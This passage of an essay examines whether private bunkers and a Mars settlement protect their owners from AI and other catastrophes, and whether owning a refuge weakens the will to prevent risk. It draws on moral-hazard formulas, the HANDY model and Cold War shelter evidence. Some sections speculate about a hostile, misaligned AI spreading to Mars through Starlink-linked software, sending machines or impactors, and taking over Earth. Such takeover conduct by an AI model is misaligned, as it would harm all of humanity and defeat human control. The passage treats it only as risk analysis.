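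In July, Musk spoke of taking as many as tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, though he admitted that this was a rather outrageous number when only a dozen or so people had ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). SpaceX was more cautious with investors, warning them that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never make commercial sense (Reuters, 2026, *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*). American law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning doesn't show that SpaceX privately doubts the plan.

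The number of launches gives a better sense of the distance left to go. Musk's 2017 paper assumed about 100 passengers per ship, so a million settlers would need 10,000 ships. A member of NASA's safety panel estimated that a single Moon landing would take around 22 launches, and Musk says six to eight, according to Teslarati's *The Starship moon landing number NASA and Elon Musk can’t agree on*. A ship bound for Mars may need a different amount of fuel, but on the Moon figures, with seven as Musk's number, the settlers would need

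10,000 × 7 = 70,000 launches, or 10,000 × 22 = 220,000.

Wall (2026) reported in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* that Musk wants to reach 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. At that rate, moving the people would take seven to 22 years, not counting their cargo. SpaceX had launched the full rocket 15 times in the three and a half years to November 2026.

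### What independence from Earth would require

Musk sensibly judges whether Mars is a real backup by asking if the settlement would die out if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. To pass this test, the settlement would have to make its own replacements for everything that wears out, spoils or gets used up.

A settlement on Mars would first need breathable air. The Martian atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide, at less than 1 per cent of the pressure on Earth. On its Perseverance rover, NASA tested a small machine that extracts oxygen from the carbon dioxide. Over 16 runs between 2021 and 2023 the machine made 122 grams, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. The method works, but a city would have to run it continuously on an enormous scale.

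Food needs even more power. If growing one person's diet under lamps takes about 170 kilowatt-hours a day, as in a closed shelter on Earth, a million people would need a constant supply of

170 × 1,000,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 7.1 million kilowatts,

roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Greenhouses could use sunlight instead, but Mars gets less than half as much as the Earth does, and its soil contains perchlorates, salts that interfere with the thyroid gland.

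Somebody would also have to repair the reactors. A lathe can make parts for other machines, but it needs hardened cutting tools, bearings, motors and lubricants, each made by a separate industry. Chips are even harder to make, since the most advanced chip-printing machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and contain about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. The settlement would also need medicines, and the World Health Organization lists more than 500 as essential. No country on Earth with a million people makes all of these things for itself.

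A Mars settlement could survive for a long time without being fully independent if it made its own heavy goods and stored the complicated ones. Mars has plenty of iron and silica for steel and glass, and chips weigh so little that settlers could bring enough for decades. Medicines are also light, but they don't keep, so they are the weak point in this plan.

### Twenty-two people or a hundred million

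Published estimates of the smallest viable settlement vary widely because they measure different things. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), a George Mason University study, simulated settlers with different skills and personalities and arrived at a minimum of 22 people. The study assumed that supplies kept arriving from Earth, so its estimate applies to an outpost and doesn't show how many people a backup would need.

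In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that a settlement would need at least 110 people to survive without supply ships. He compared the hours of work that survival requires with the hours a group has available. Larger groups do better because many people can share one furnace or greenhouse. The result depends on his assumptions about how long each job would take, and nobody has done any of these jobs on Mars.

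Maintaining genetic variety may require more people. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 for a voyage between stars lasting several generations. His range is far above Rodriguez's minimum because he wanted a comfortable margin in case a disaster struck the population on the way.

Musk's million is a rough guess at how many people an industrial economy needs. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining today's technology would take at least 100 million. If Stross is closer to the truth, Musk could reach his target and collect his shares with a settlement that still fails his own test.

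Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began researching *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts and ended up as sceptics. Their most basic objection is that a settlement has to produce children, and nobody knows whether a woman could safely carry a child in 38 per cent of the Earth's gravity. The record for a single stay in space is 437 days, which a Russian cosmonaut spent in low orbit, where the Earth's magnetic field blocks much of the radiation. On the Martian surface, NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 0.67 millisieverts a day. At that dose a settler without shielding would reach NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in

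600 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 900 days, or about two and a half years.

Most settlers would therefore live underground, in something very like a bunker.

The Weinersmiths also reject Mars as a near-term backup. Even after a nuclear war or severe climate change, Earth would be a much easier place to survive because it would still have breathable air, liquid water and normal gravity. They would rather spend decades studying reproduction and closed ecosystems, then send a large group at once. Their argument is weaker for a disaster that kills everyone on Earth than for one that damages the planet.

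### Which comes first?

Musk's own predictions put superhuman AI well before a self-sustaining Mars city. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted AI smarter than any single person by 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031. A month later, he said he expected work on a Mars city to begin between 2031 and 2033. He estimated in a 2017 paper that a self-sustaining civilisation would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship. If that ship landed in 2029, the settlement would become self-sustaining between 2069 and 2129.

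Other forecasts for AGI are later than Musk's, but most still put it before a Mars settlement would be ready. As of July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 in its June 2026 results, assuming that AGI comes before 2100. The settlement might be ready by 2050 if everything went as fast as Musk hoped in February. A catastrophe might also come decades after AGI, or never.

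Advanced AI could also speed up the building. *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that Jim Cantrell, who was on SpaceX's founding team, expects robots to build the settlement before any people arrive, with satellites providing their computing power. That might save decades, but the settlers would then live in a city that AI systems had designed and built, so it would be a poor backup against a fault in those systems.

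### The four catastrophes, seen from Mars

Mass unemployment on Earth might stop the ships to Mars, even though rioters would not get there. A young settlement would have little to sell and would depend on money from investors or taxpayers, who might have other priorities if a third of the workforce were out of a job.

A seizure of power on Earth would matter just as much to the settlers at first. Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, has asked customers to accept that Mars is a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, however, a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people on board, and it must supervise what its companies do in space. New rulers in Washington could also ground the rockets. Once the settlement was independent, the six-month journey would be a real obstacle to an army. But the astrobiologist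 Charles Cockell has warned that settlers could end up with a tyrant of their own, because whoever controls the oxygen has power over everyone who breathes it.

If infrastructure collapsed on Earth, Mars would be one of the best places to be, provided the settlement could survive without supplies from Earth. Until it could, Mars would be one of the worst, because a spare part that failed to arrive could kill every settler and the air outside is unbreathable. An independent settlement would also be very well protected from a pandemic, since anyone who caught a fast-moving disease on Earth would fall ill long before the ship landed.

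A hostile AI could reach Mars more easily than an army or a virus could. SpaceX plans to link first the Moon and then Mars to its Starlink network, according to Mediasat's *Elon Musk promises SpaceX connectivity across the solar system* (2026). Software could then travel to Mars as fast as a radio signal, which takes between three and 22 minutes. Settlers could switch off the link, but they would already depend on software from Earth to run the air supply, the reactors and the robots. If that software included a misaligned system, the system would already be on Mars when the link went down.

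The AI could also send machines, which don't need food, air or a return ticket. It wouldn't even have to land them gently. A dense load of 100 tonnes that hit the ground at six kilometres a second would carry

½ × 100,000 × 6,000² = 1.8 × 10¹² joules,

about as much energy as 430 tonnes of TNT, and buried homes might not withstand that. An AI that used the whole solar system's resources would not need to attack at all. The collectors around the Sun that Soares imagines would freeze Mars along with the Earth.

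A settlement on Mars could survive if the AI's aims were limited to Earth, or if a takeover attempt killed everyone on Earth and then broke down. In the second case, an independent settlement could save humanity when no shelter on Earth did. But the AI would have to fail after winning on Earth and before reaching Mars.

### Would spreading out make humanity safer?

Philosophers disagree about whether settling space lowers the risk of extinction, and about whether settling Mars is permissible. Ian Stoner argued in 2017 that humans should not colonise Mars, because settlers would spoil a place that scientists ought to preserve for study and no other consideration was weighty enough to justify that. Joseph Gottlieb replied in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) that protecting humanity from extinction is weighty enough. He argues only that settlement is permissible, and thinks that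 showing a duty to settle Mars would take further argument, partly because people care less about benefits far in the future.

Émile Torres argues in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018) that settling space would make things worse. As people spread out, their descendants would develop different bodies, cultures and political systems. No government could police them across such distances, and each group would have terrible weapons and little idea of what the others intended. Attacking first might then look like the safest choice. The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered in 2019 that settling space remains humanity's only long-term option, since the Earth will not last forever. Torres's argument applies most strongly to many settlements around distant stars. A single city on Mars that still needed medicine from Earth would have little reason to start a war.

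In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that the technology for moving asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it, and that rivalry in space could make nuclear war more likely. He also worries that if the countries of the Earth agreed to ban a dangerous technology, a settlement outside their reach could go on developing it. This is a serious problem for a backup against AI, because a ban on superintelligence would have to hold on both planets. A small settlement would struggle to build the necessary chips, but Musk already plans factories on the Moon to make AI satellites.

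The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) show how much Mars could contribute even if Gottlieb is right. Over the next century, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) at one in a million from an asteroid or comet, one in 30 from an engineered pandemic and one in ten from misaligned AI. Suppose a settlement became independent after 50 years and from then on removed the whole pandemic risk, and that this risk is spread evenly over the century. It would lower the total by

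1/30 × 1/2 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

That is a large benefit if the numbers are roughly right, and much larger than the benefit against asteroids. But a Mars settlement would hardly change the AI risk, which is three times the size of the pandemic risk. Cheaper shelters on Earth, such as the isolated, permanently staffed ones that Baum and colleagues propose, might also provide much of the protection against pandemics, and sooner.

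### Saving the species and saving the owner

A million people living on Mars would ensure humanity's survival whether or not the person who paid for the rockets was among them. Musk seems to accept this. In 2018 he rejected the idea of Mars as an escape hatch for rich people and said the first settlers would face a good chance of dying. He was 55 in 2026, so on his February timetable he would be at least 75 before the city existed, and on the timetable in his 2017 paper he would be at least 97 before it could support itself.

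During those decades a settler would be worse off than a New Zealander in almost any of the four catastrophes, because the settler might run short of air rather than diesel. An owner who moved to Mars in the 2030s to get away from AI would accept daily danger to avoid a threat he might never face, and he would give up most of his influence over how the technology developed on Earth.

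## Why might believing in a refuge weaken the will to reduce the risk?

Unlike most people who store emergency food, some refuge owners can influence how fast companies build advanced AI, because they run those companies, invest in them or know the politicians who regulate them. An owner who expects to sit out a catastrophe in safety may put less effort into preventing it. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care to avoid a loss because one expects to be shielded from it. The effect depends on how well the owner thinks the refuge would work, so even a useless bunker could make him careless.

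### Outrunning the exhaust

Rushkoff left his meeting in the desert convinced that the five rich men wanted more than advice on bunkers. They talked about sovereignty and autonomy, and he thought they were looking for a way to justify what he calls the "insulation equation", the question of whether a person can earn enough money to protect himself from the damage he does by earning it. Rushkoff compares this to building a car fast enough to escape its own exhaust fumes. He calls the outlook "The Mindset" in his writing, including the book *Survival of the Richest* (2022).

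The equation can balance, at least on paper. Suppose a catastrophe would cost an owner 100, in whatever units he uses to measure his own welfare. If his company races ahead, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, but the profits buy a refuge that would prevent 60 per cent of his loss. If the company slows down, the chance is 8 per cent, but he can only afford a refuge that would prevent half. His expected losses are

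racing: 0.10 × 100 × 0.4 = 4

slowing down: 0.08 × 100 × 0.5 = 4.

Racing makes him no less safe, while everyone without a refuge faces a chance of disaster that is a quarter higher.

A refuge may weaken its owner's will to reduce the risk simply by making disaster look less bad to him. The assumption that he also needs more profit to buy more protection is weak. Someone with $200 billion can already afford any shelter on the market, and another billion won't get him loyal guards or a working hospital after a collapse. He could slow down AI development without giving up any safety.

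The writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor made a broader argument in a 2025 Guardian essay on what they call "end times fascism". Klein told Democracy Now! that technology billionaires and the populist right have both "given up on this world". The billionaires put their hopes in space or AI. She heard advertisements for gold and 90 days of ready-to-eat meals on the show of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. She said that in the populist version, the nation is the bunker and immigrants are left outside. She compared both visions to the Rapture, with wealth or citizenship deciding who is saved. Klein and Taylor expanded the essay into a book, *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World* (2026), about people who make the world unlivable and then try to shield themselves from the results.

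Klein's claims about motive are hard to check. Someone can pay for rockets and still care what happens on Earth, and she said that these groups don't share a coherent agenda. But the argument about incentives depends only on people with a way out expecting to lose less than everyone else, whether or not they have given up on the world.

### Leaving instead of complaining

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) described two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a country gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and push for improvement, which he called voice. He argued that exit can badly weaken voice when the people who leave are the ones who care most about quality. His best-known example is public schools. Parents who move their children to private schools are often those who would otherwise have fought hardest to stop the decline,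 as *The Efficacy of Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay on the Los Angeles schools, explains.

Hirschman thought Americans were especially inclined to leave rather than protest, because settlers had left Europe instead of reforming it and their descendants could move west. He asked why anyone would risk trouble by speaking up if they could always go somewhere else. He wrote that such emigrants soon "couldn't care less" about the communities they had left. If refuge owners are like them, a society could lose some of its most influential critics before most people recognized the danger.

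Unlike a parent who has moved a child to a private school, though, the owner of a refuge hasn't left yet. An owner in San Francisco can still vote there and telephone a senator, so he keeps his voice until he flies out. Hirschman also recognised that the possibility of exit can make voice more effective, because people take a complaint more seriously when the person making it might leave. A rich engineer with a house abroad may find it easier to resign in protest or criticise a powerful government than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings.

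Hirschman's argument about parents who leave a public school for a private one doesn't neatly fit the people who run AI companies, who are more like the school's managers than its parents. It applies better to investors, employees and rich neighbours who could press the companies to take more care. Parents who pay for a private school still have to live among badly educated people, so their exit is only partial. Exit from an AI catastrophe might also be partial, or impossible, and a refuge owner who understood this would have good reason to keep pressing the companies.

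### How wealth can delay bad news

A mathematical model suggests a different way for insulation to do harm. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted equations that biologists use for wolves and rabbits, with people as the predators and natural resources as the prey. The model tracks commoners (C), elites (E), nature (N) and stored wealth (W):

C′ = (b − d₁) × C

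E′ = (b − d₂) × E

N′ = g × N × (K − N) − δ × C × N

W′ = δ × C × N − everything that commoners and elites consume.

The ′ mark means the rate of change. The birth rate is b, and d₁ and d₂ are the death rates of commoners and elites. Nature regrows towards a maximum, K, at a speed that depends on g, and δ measures how much each worker extracts. Only commoners work, but both classes live on the stored wealth. Death rates rise from 1 per cent a year in good times to 7 per cent in a full famine.

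In the scenarios that end badly, each member of the elite consumes 100 times as much as a commoner. Commoners begin to starve when stored wealth drops below a threshold set by the size of the population. Elites begin to starve only when it drops to a hundredth of that threshold.

In one run of their model, Motesharrei and colleagues added a tiny number of elites to a society that was stable without them. Almost nothing changed for about 500 years. Then the elites multiplied and used up the wealth, the commoners died out, and the elites followed. The collapse came more than 400 years after wealth peaked. In another run, workers extracted resources at 15 times the sustainable rate. The elites thrived for longer than the commoners but eventually starved too. An unequal society could still settle into a stable state when elites consumed only ten times as much as commoners and birth rates were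 kept in check.

Motesharrei and colleagues think a similar "buffer of wealth" may help explain why Roman and Mayan elites seemed oblivious to the decline around them. Opponents of reform could also point to the long stable period as proof that nothing was wrong. This differs from moral hazard because these elites notice the danger too late, rather than weighing it up and accepting it. A billionaire with private doctors, guards and water could make the same mistake without ever thinking about his bunker, at least in a slow crisis such as mass unemployment, but his wealth would not delay the effects of a sudden AI takeover.

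HANDY can't show that real elites behave this way, because its elites never make decisions. Inequality also stays fixed within each scenario, a limitation that Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge. An early warning would therefore change nothing in the model. Motesharrei and colleagues present HANDY as a tool for thought experiments and say it doesn't describe any particular society.

Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist whose work on collapse the paper cites repeatedly, was much harsher. In Discover's *Judging the merits of a media hyped collapse study*, he called the paper "trivial and deeply flawed" and said the researchers didn't seem to understand his work. Mathematicians have taken more interest in the model. In *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, Akhavan and Yorke (2019) investigated whether they could prove that both populations die out under certain conditions. *The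 HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) extends the model to resources that don't grow back. These papers clarify what follows from the model's assumptions, but Tainter objected to the assumptions themselves.

### What prevention is worth to an owner

In a 1972 article, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Safer wiring is self-protection against a house fire, and a sprinkler is self-insurance. Slowing down a dangerous technology is self-protection against the collapse of society, and a refuge is self-insurance. People who trust their refuge might therefore do less to slow the technology down. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same terms to countries. A government that trusted its border wall might likewise spend less on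 preventing the wars and famines that drive people to it.

Ordinary insurance doesn't have to make people careless, because an insurer can charge a customer less if it can see that he has made a loss less likely. By the formula in Healthcare Economist's summary of Ehrlich and Becker's article, a fair insurer would charge about 11 cents for each dollar of cover when the chance of loss is 10 per cent, and about 9 cents when it is 8 per cent. If the insurer can't observe the customer's precautions, he gets no discount, and Ehrlich and Becker expected insurance to discourage such precautions. Refuge owners are in a similar position, since Hubbard, the bunker maker, has no reason to charge a buyer less for having made the world safer.

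Call the cut in the chance of catastrophe Δp, the owner's loss if it happens L, the share of that loss he thinks his refuge would prevent s, and the cost of prevention to him c. If he considers only his own interests, prevention pays when

Δp × L × (1 − s) > c.

Let the loss be 100, and suppose that slowing down would cut the risk by 2 percentage points and cost him 1. The left-hand side is his gain from slowing down:

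| Share of the loss the refuge prevents | Gain from slowing down | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Yes |
| 5 per cent | 1.9 | Yes |
| 50 per cent | 1.0 | Break-even |
| 60 per cent | 0.8 | No |

Suppose he believes the refuge would prevent 60 per cent of his loss, when it would prevent only 5 per cent. He therefore decides not to slow down. He saves 1 but gives up a benefit of 1.9, leaving him 0.9 worse off. His false belief is enough to cause this harm, even though the refuge hardly works.

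If the refuge really did prevent 60 per cent, refusing to slow down would be in his interest but still bad for others. A thousand people with the same loss at stake and no refuge would each have gained 2 from the slowdown, so he would have deprived them of 2,000 in total to save himself 1.

The break-even point depends heavily on the cost:

s = 1 − c ÷ (Δp × L).

If slowing down cost the owner only 0.2, he would refuse only if he believed the refuge prevented more than 90 per cent of his loss. If it cost 1.8, he would refuse if he believed the refuge prevented just over 10 per cent. Above a cost of 2, he wouldn't slow down even without a refuge. The refuge therefore changes the decision only for owners who would otherwise find slowing down worthwhile, but whose benefit from it doesn't far exceed the cost.

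A belief of 50 per cent is also demanding, because s is the share of everything the owner would lose that he expects the refuge to save, not just his chance of survival. Suppose his life accounts for 60 of the 100, and his company, friends and ordinary pleasures, which no refuge can save, account for the other 40. If he thinks the refuge has a one-in-three chance of keeping him alive, he expects it to prevent a loss of 20. Slowing down is then worth 1.6 to him, so he does it. To break even, he would have to think the refuge had a five-in-six chance of keeping him alive. Someone who believes a seller's promise that a shelter can sustain its residents indefinitely might think so.

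Rushkoff also raises the possibility that some of the men he met see the apocalypse as an excuse to leave everyone else behind. An owner who expected to be better off after a collapse would have an s above 1. At 1.2, his gain from slowing down would be −0.4, so he would oppose prevention even if it were free. Such people are probably rare among billionaires, because their fortunes are mostly shares that a collapse would wipe out.

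### Rivals who keep going

Competition may stop an owner from slowing down whether or not he has a refuge. Suppose ten companies are building advanced AI, and the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points for each one that slows down, or 2 points if they all do. If each owner values a one-point reduction at 1 unit and loses 1 unit by slowing down, he gains only 0.2 units from his own slowdown, so nobody slows down. Each owner would also like to free-ride by carrying on while the other nine slow down, since he would get most of the safety without the loss.

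The refuge still matters if the owners can negotiate. Under a binding agreement each would give up 1 and gain 2, so owners without refuges would sign. An owner who thought his refuge would prevent 60 per cent of his loss would gain only 0.8, less than the 1 he gave up, and might lobby against the deal. Competition therefore moves the moral hazard from decisions inside companies to the politics of regulation.

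An agreement might also reduce what each owner would lose by slowing down, because no company would fall behind its rivals. If it cut that loss to 0.5, the owner who believed in 60 per cent protection would now sign, and he would refuse only if he believed in more than 75 per cent. Some refuge owners who would never slow down alone might then support rules that applied to everyone.

### People outside the door

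The formula assumes that the owner cares only about himself, but most people would be horrified by the deaths of friends, employees and strangers. If A stands for how bad that would be for him, prevention pays when

Δp × (L × (1 − s) + A) > c.

An owner who believes his refuge offers 60 per cent protection will slow down if the fate of everyone outside matters to him more than a tenth as much as his own ruin. This low threshold may be the best reason to doubt that refuges do much harm.

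But a refuge could lower A. Once it has room for his children and closest friends, the people he cares about most are no longer outside. Planning to defend its gate may also lead him to see strangers as a threat. Rushkoff thinks most billionaire preppers would rather keep their moral dilemmas out of sight than prevent them. JC Cole, the refuge-farm developer who dreaded having to turn away a hungry mother, is an exception.

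### Does a shelter keep the danger in mind?

Preparing for a disaster can also lead someone to try to prevent it, as in Cole's case. After analysing the threats, he told Rushkoff that preparing for a calamity required the same measures as preventing one. A person who has worked out how many filters and how much insulin a household needs for three years probably has a better idea of what a collapse would be like than someone who has never thought about it.

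Other writers expect a refuge to calm its owner. In *Why billionaires building doomsday bunkers can't predict the next global catastrophe* (Pearls and Irritations), Michael Cohen calls the bunker a "psychological comfort object" for people used to being in control. He thinks extreme privilege leads them to overestimate dramatic dangers and underestimate slow ones such as inequality. Howard Yu, a professor of strategy, warns in *What tech's survivalist billionaires should be doing instead* (IMD) that escapism can create a false sense of security. Neither article offers evidence about how owners behave after they buy a shelter. Both effects are plausible, and an owner could worry more about disaster in general while feeling less urgency about stopping any particular one.

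### When the owner expects no protection from AI

If an owner thinks no shelter would help against a hostile AI, s is zero for that danger and the gain from reducing it is again the full 2. If Altman believes this, as he said in 2023, his stockpile gives him no reason to be careless about a hostile AI.

But slowing down AI might also reduce other dangers, such as riots over lost jobs or a cyberattack on the power grid, and the same owner may think his refuge works well against those. Suppose it would prevent 60 per cent of his loss from them and nothing if an AI turned hostile. If the 2 percentage points are split equally between the two kinds of danger, his gain is

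0.01 × 100 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 × 0.4 = 1.4,

and slowing down is still worth a cost of 1. If he thinks only 0.25 points of the reduction concern a hostile AI and 1.75 concern the rest, it becomes

0.0025 × 100 × 1 + 0.0175 × 100 × 0.4 = 0.95,

and he no longer slows down. An AI executive who privately considers a takeover far-fetched but expects unrest could therefore be subject to moral hazard, even if he says quite sincerely that no bunker would stop a superintelligence.

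## Is there evidence that private refuges make elites less careful?

No published study seems to have measured whether AI executives who own refuges take less care over AI than executives who don't, and nobody has a reliable list of owners to study. Rushkoff and Klein give reasons to expect a difference. The closest evidence comes from people facing other dangers, such as American households and Soviet officials in the Cold War, people who drink bottled water, and volunteers in experiments on climate policy.

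### The fallout shelters that few people built

Andrew Szasz, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued in *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007) that private protection reduces support for public remedies, an effect he calls political anaesthesia. A quarantine normally isolates sick people to protect everyone else. In what Szasz calls an "inverted quarantine", people isolate themselves from a danger that seems too big to contain, for example by moving to a gated estate or drinking bottled water. UC Santa Cruz (2008) quoted him as saying that such people recognise the problem but "have given up on any hope of collective improvement".

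One of his main cases is the American argument over fallout shelters. On 25 July 1961, with the Soviet Union threatening Western access to Berlin, President Kennedy told a television audience of 50 million that he wanted every citizen to know how to protect his family from an attack. According to American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom—d*, the country had only about 1,500 home shelters when he took office. Officials then handed out 22 million copies of a booklet on building them, and within two months the number of shelter manufacturers rose from 40 to several hundred.

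Few Americans bought fallout shelters. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Fallout Shelters Never Caught On* (2011) puts sales at about 200,000 in a population of 180 million, or one shelter for every 900 people. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, only 19 of 3.5 million residents had applied for a shelter permit by mid-November. The following May, a Chicago manufacturer estimated that about 600 of his competitors had gone out of business.

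Part of the reason was moral. A hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had put four rifles in his shelter to shoot neighbours who tried to get in. A Jesuit priest defended such shooting as self-defence, but the Episcopal bishop of Washington called it "utterly immoral". The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, then ambassador to India, attacked a draft government pamphlet that suggested taking the family out to sea. *Shop Till You Drop?* (Lott, 2008), a critical review of Szasz's book, quotes his memo to Kennedy calling it "a design for saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats", since few car workers owned a cabin cruiser.

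Other people doubted that the shelters worked. One official inspected 30 and found that 27 failed the minimum requirements. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* describes homeowners who distrusted both the shelters and the salesmen.

Szasz thinks Americans considered buying private protection from nuclear war, decided against it, and so helped bring about arms-control agreements. Heibel, in *Unintended Protection Factor*, writes that public anger about the shelter programme shifted increasingly to above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty banned in 1963. If they are right, the offer of private protection increased the demand for prevention, perhaps because it made people picture the war.

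The link to arms control is doubtful. Lott points out that many owners hid their shelters, so the boom may have been bigger than it looked. He also suggests that the Soviet government may have made concessions because so many Americans seemed ready to sit out a war in backyard shelters. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments, is a simpler explanation for the test ban.

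Americans also rejected shelters less firmly than the sales suggest. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) reports on 1,828 interviews in nine north-eastern communities in early 1963. The government's civil defence office paid for the interviews. Six in ten people with an opinion favoured shelters, and more than half said they would definitely or probably build one if they had the money or the space. Only a third of those who had never seriously thought of building one said this was because they opposed the programme.

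Interviewers also visited 76 homes whose owners said they had a shelter. These owners tended to be more involved in community affairs than other people, whereas Szasz's account implies that they would have withdrawn from public life. They also tended to be richer and better educated. Most expected to let in as many neighbours as they could. They were more willing than others to accept armed force as a tool of national policy, and they tended to dislike the idea of moving money from weapons to medical research. But they didn't favour attacking first, and they were as supportive as others of a strong world organisation that would limit the use of force.

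These interviews can't show that shelters changed anyone's mind, because the researchers didn't interview the owners before they built. People who already accepted the use of force may have been more likely to build. The owners also had little reason to feel safe. Only half the shelters were structurally adequate by official standards, 13 had ventilators, and few owners had great confidence that theirs would save them. A billionaire who trusts his bunker might behave quite differently.

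Levine and Modell also covered 110 community leaders, including mayors, police chiefs and newspaper editors. This is the closest thing to a survey of elites and their refuges. The leaders worried less about war than the public did, but fifteen had built shelters and a third had taken some other precaution. Fifteen is too few to show whether leaders with shelters behaved differently from the rest.

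### Did shelters make leaders readier to risk war?

Cold War strategists had a similar argument about whether civil defence would make governments less careful. Some, mostly in the Air Force, believed the United States could fight a limited nuclear war against military targets and wanted civil defence to protect the population during it. Many of their critics in the Army and Navy preferred a stable deterrent, in which neither side would attack first because neither could protect its people. Waskow (1961), in *Civil defense*, a pamphlet distributed by a Quaker peace group, took the critics' side. Supporters said civil defence would "stiffen the national will", which Waskow took to mean that the government would be more likely to go to the brink of war over a place like Berlin than to negotiate. He thought belief in the shelters might push a government that way even if they didn't work.

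Some shelter builders welcomed this effect and told their neighbours that a protected country could be tougher with the Russians. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued for more American shelters because, if the Soviet Union alone could limit its casualties, its leaders might think they could strike and survive retaliation. It argued that equal protection would make war less likely. Waskow and the Heritage Foundation disagreed about policy, but both assumed that shelters can embolden leaders who trust them.

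American intelligence agencies considered whether shelters made leaders less careful in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union had a large civil defence programme and the United States had almost none. According to the National Security Council's summary of their work, *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977), the Soviet Union had shelters for about 110,000 leaders and at least 10 to 20 per cent of its urban population. The agencies estimated that an American attack on economic targets would kill 50 to 70 million people if the Soviet Union had less than two hours to prepare, and 5 to 10 million if it had more than a week.

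Even so, the agencies concluded that these defences would "not embolden" Soviet leaders to deliberately run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because the leaders could not be confident that the protection would work and nothing could save their industry. American experts weren't confident either. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, by Congress's technology office, contrasts a CIA estimate that a week's preparation would hold casualties to the low tens of millions with an arms-control agency's view that civil defence could do little against a major attack. AI executives have even less evidence about whether a bunker would protect them from a hostile AI.

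The agencies were judging the thoughts of foreign leaders from a distance, and they considered only deliberate risk-taking, though a leader could also become careless without deciding to. The careers of individual leaders are also hard to interpret. Kennedy had a bunker on Peanut Island, near his family's house in Palm Beach, from about the end of 1961. He had it both during the Cuban missile crisis and when his government signed the test ban treaty ten months later, so it can't explain why he ran a great risk in the first case and reduced a risk in the second.

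### Bottled water, flood insurance and a cooler planet

Szasz also applied his theory to drinking water. He argued that people who distrust tap water buy bottled water and stop worrying about the tap, so political support for repairing the system weakens and the repairs go unfunded. The political scientists Manuel Teodoro, Samantha Zuhlke and David Switzer offer some support for this in *The Profits of Distrust* (2022), arguing that Americans who give up on tap water also tend to take less part in politics. But they trace both habits to distrust of government, so buying bottled water may be more a symptom of political withdrawal than a cause of it.

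Public spending on water has also continued. Bottled water has outsold soft drinks in the United States since 2016, yet in 2021 Congress approved more than $50 billion for water infrastructure. Congress might have acted sooner if fewer voters had switched to bottled water. Lott similarly notes that governments restricted the chemicals destroying the ozone layer even though health campaigns urged people to wear sunscreen, an inverted quarantine against skin cancer.

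Disaster insurance offers more direct evidence, because researchers can check whether insured households take fewer precautions. Paul Hudson and colleagues (2017) did this with survey data from Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard. But those households were protecting their own homes, while most of the harm from an AI executive's carelessness would fall on other people.

The most systematic experiments concern solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight. It resembles a refuge because it would reduce the damage without removing the cause, but unlike a bunker it would affect everybody. Critics fear that people who hear about it will do less to cut emissions.

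Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) recruited 2,500 Americans for *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* and kept the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks. The advertisement didn't mention that the study focused on climate, so people with strong opinions on the subject had no special reason to join. Each participant read three texts on different topics. One group read a text about solar geoengineering, another read one about ordinary ways of limiting climate change, and a third read nothing about climate. Participants could then give money they had earned in the study to climate charities and click on climate petitions. They also reported whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to cut their own emissions.

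Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and further tests indicated that any effect was too small to matter much. But participants could earn at most 45 pence to spend or keep, whereas slowing down an AI company could cost its owner billions.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also describe earlier experiments by Raimi, Cherry, Merk, Fairbrother and others, which had conflicting results. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues have since tested 2,509 Americans in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025), and Merk and Wagner ran an experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people.

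| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Effect of hearing about geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Raimi and colleagues (2019) | Support for cutting emissions | Fell |
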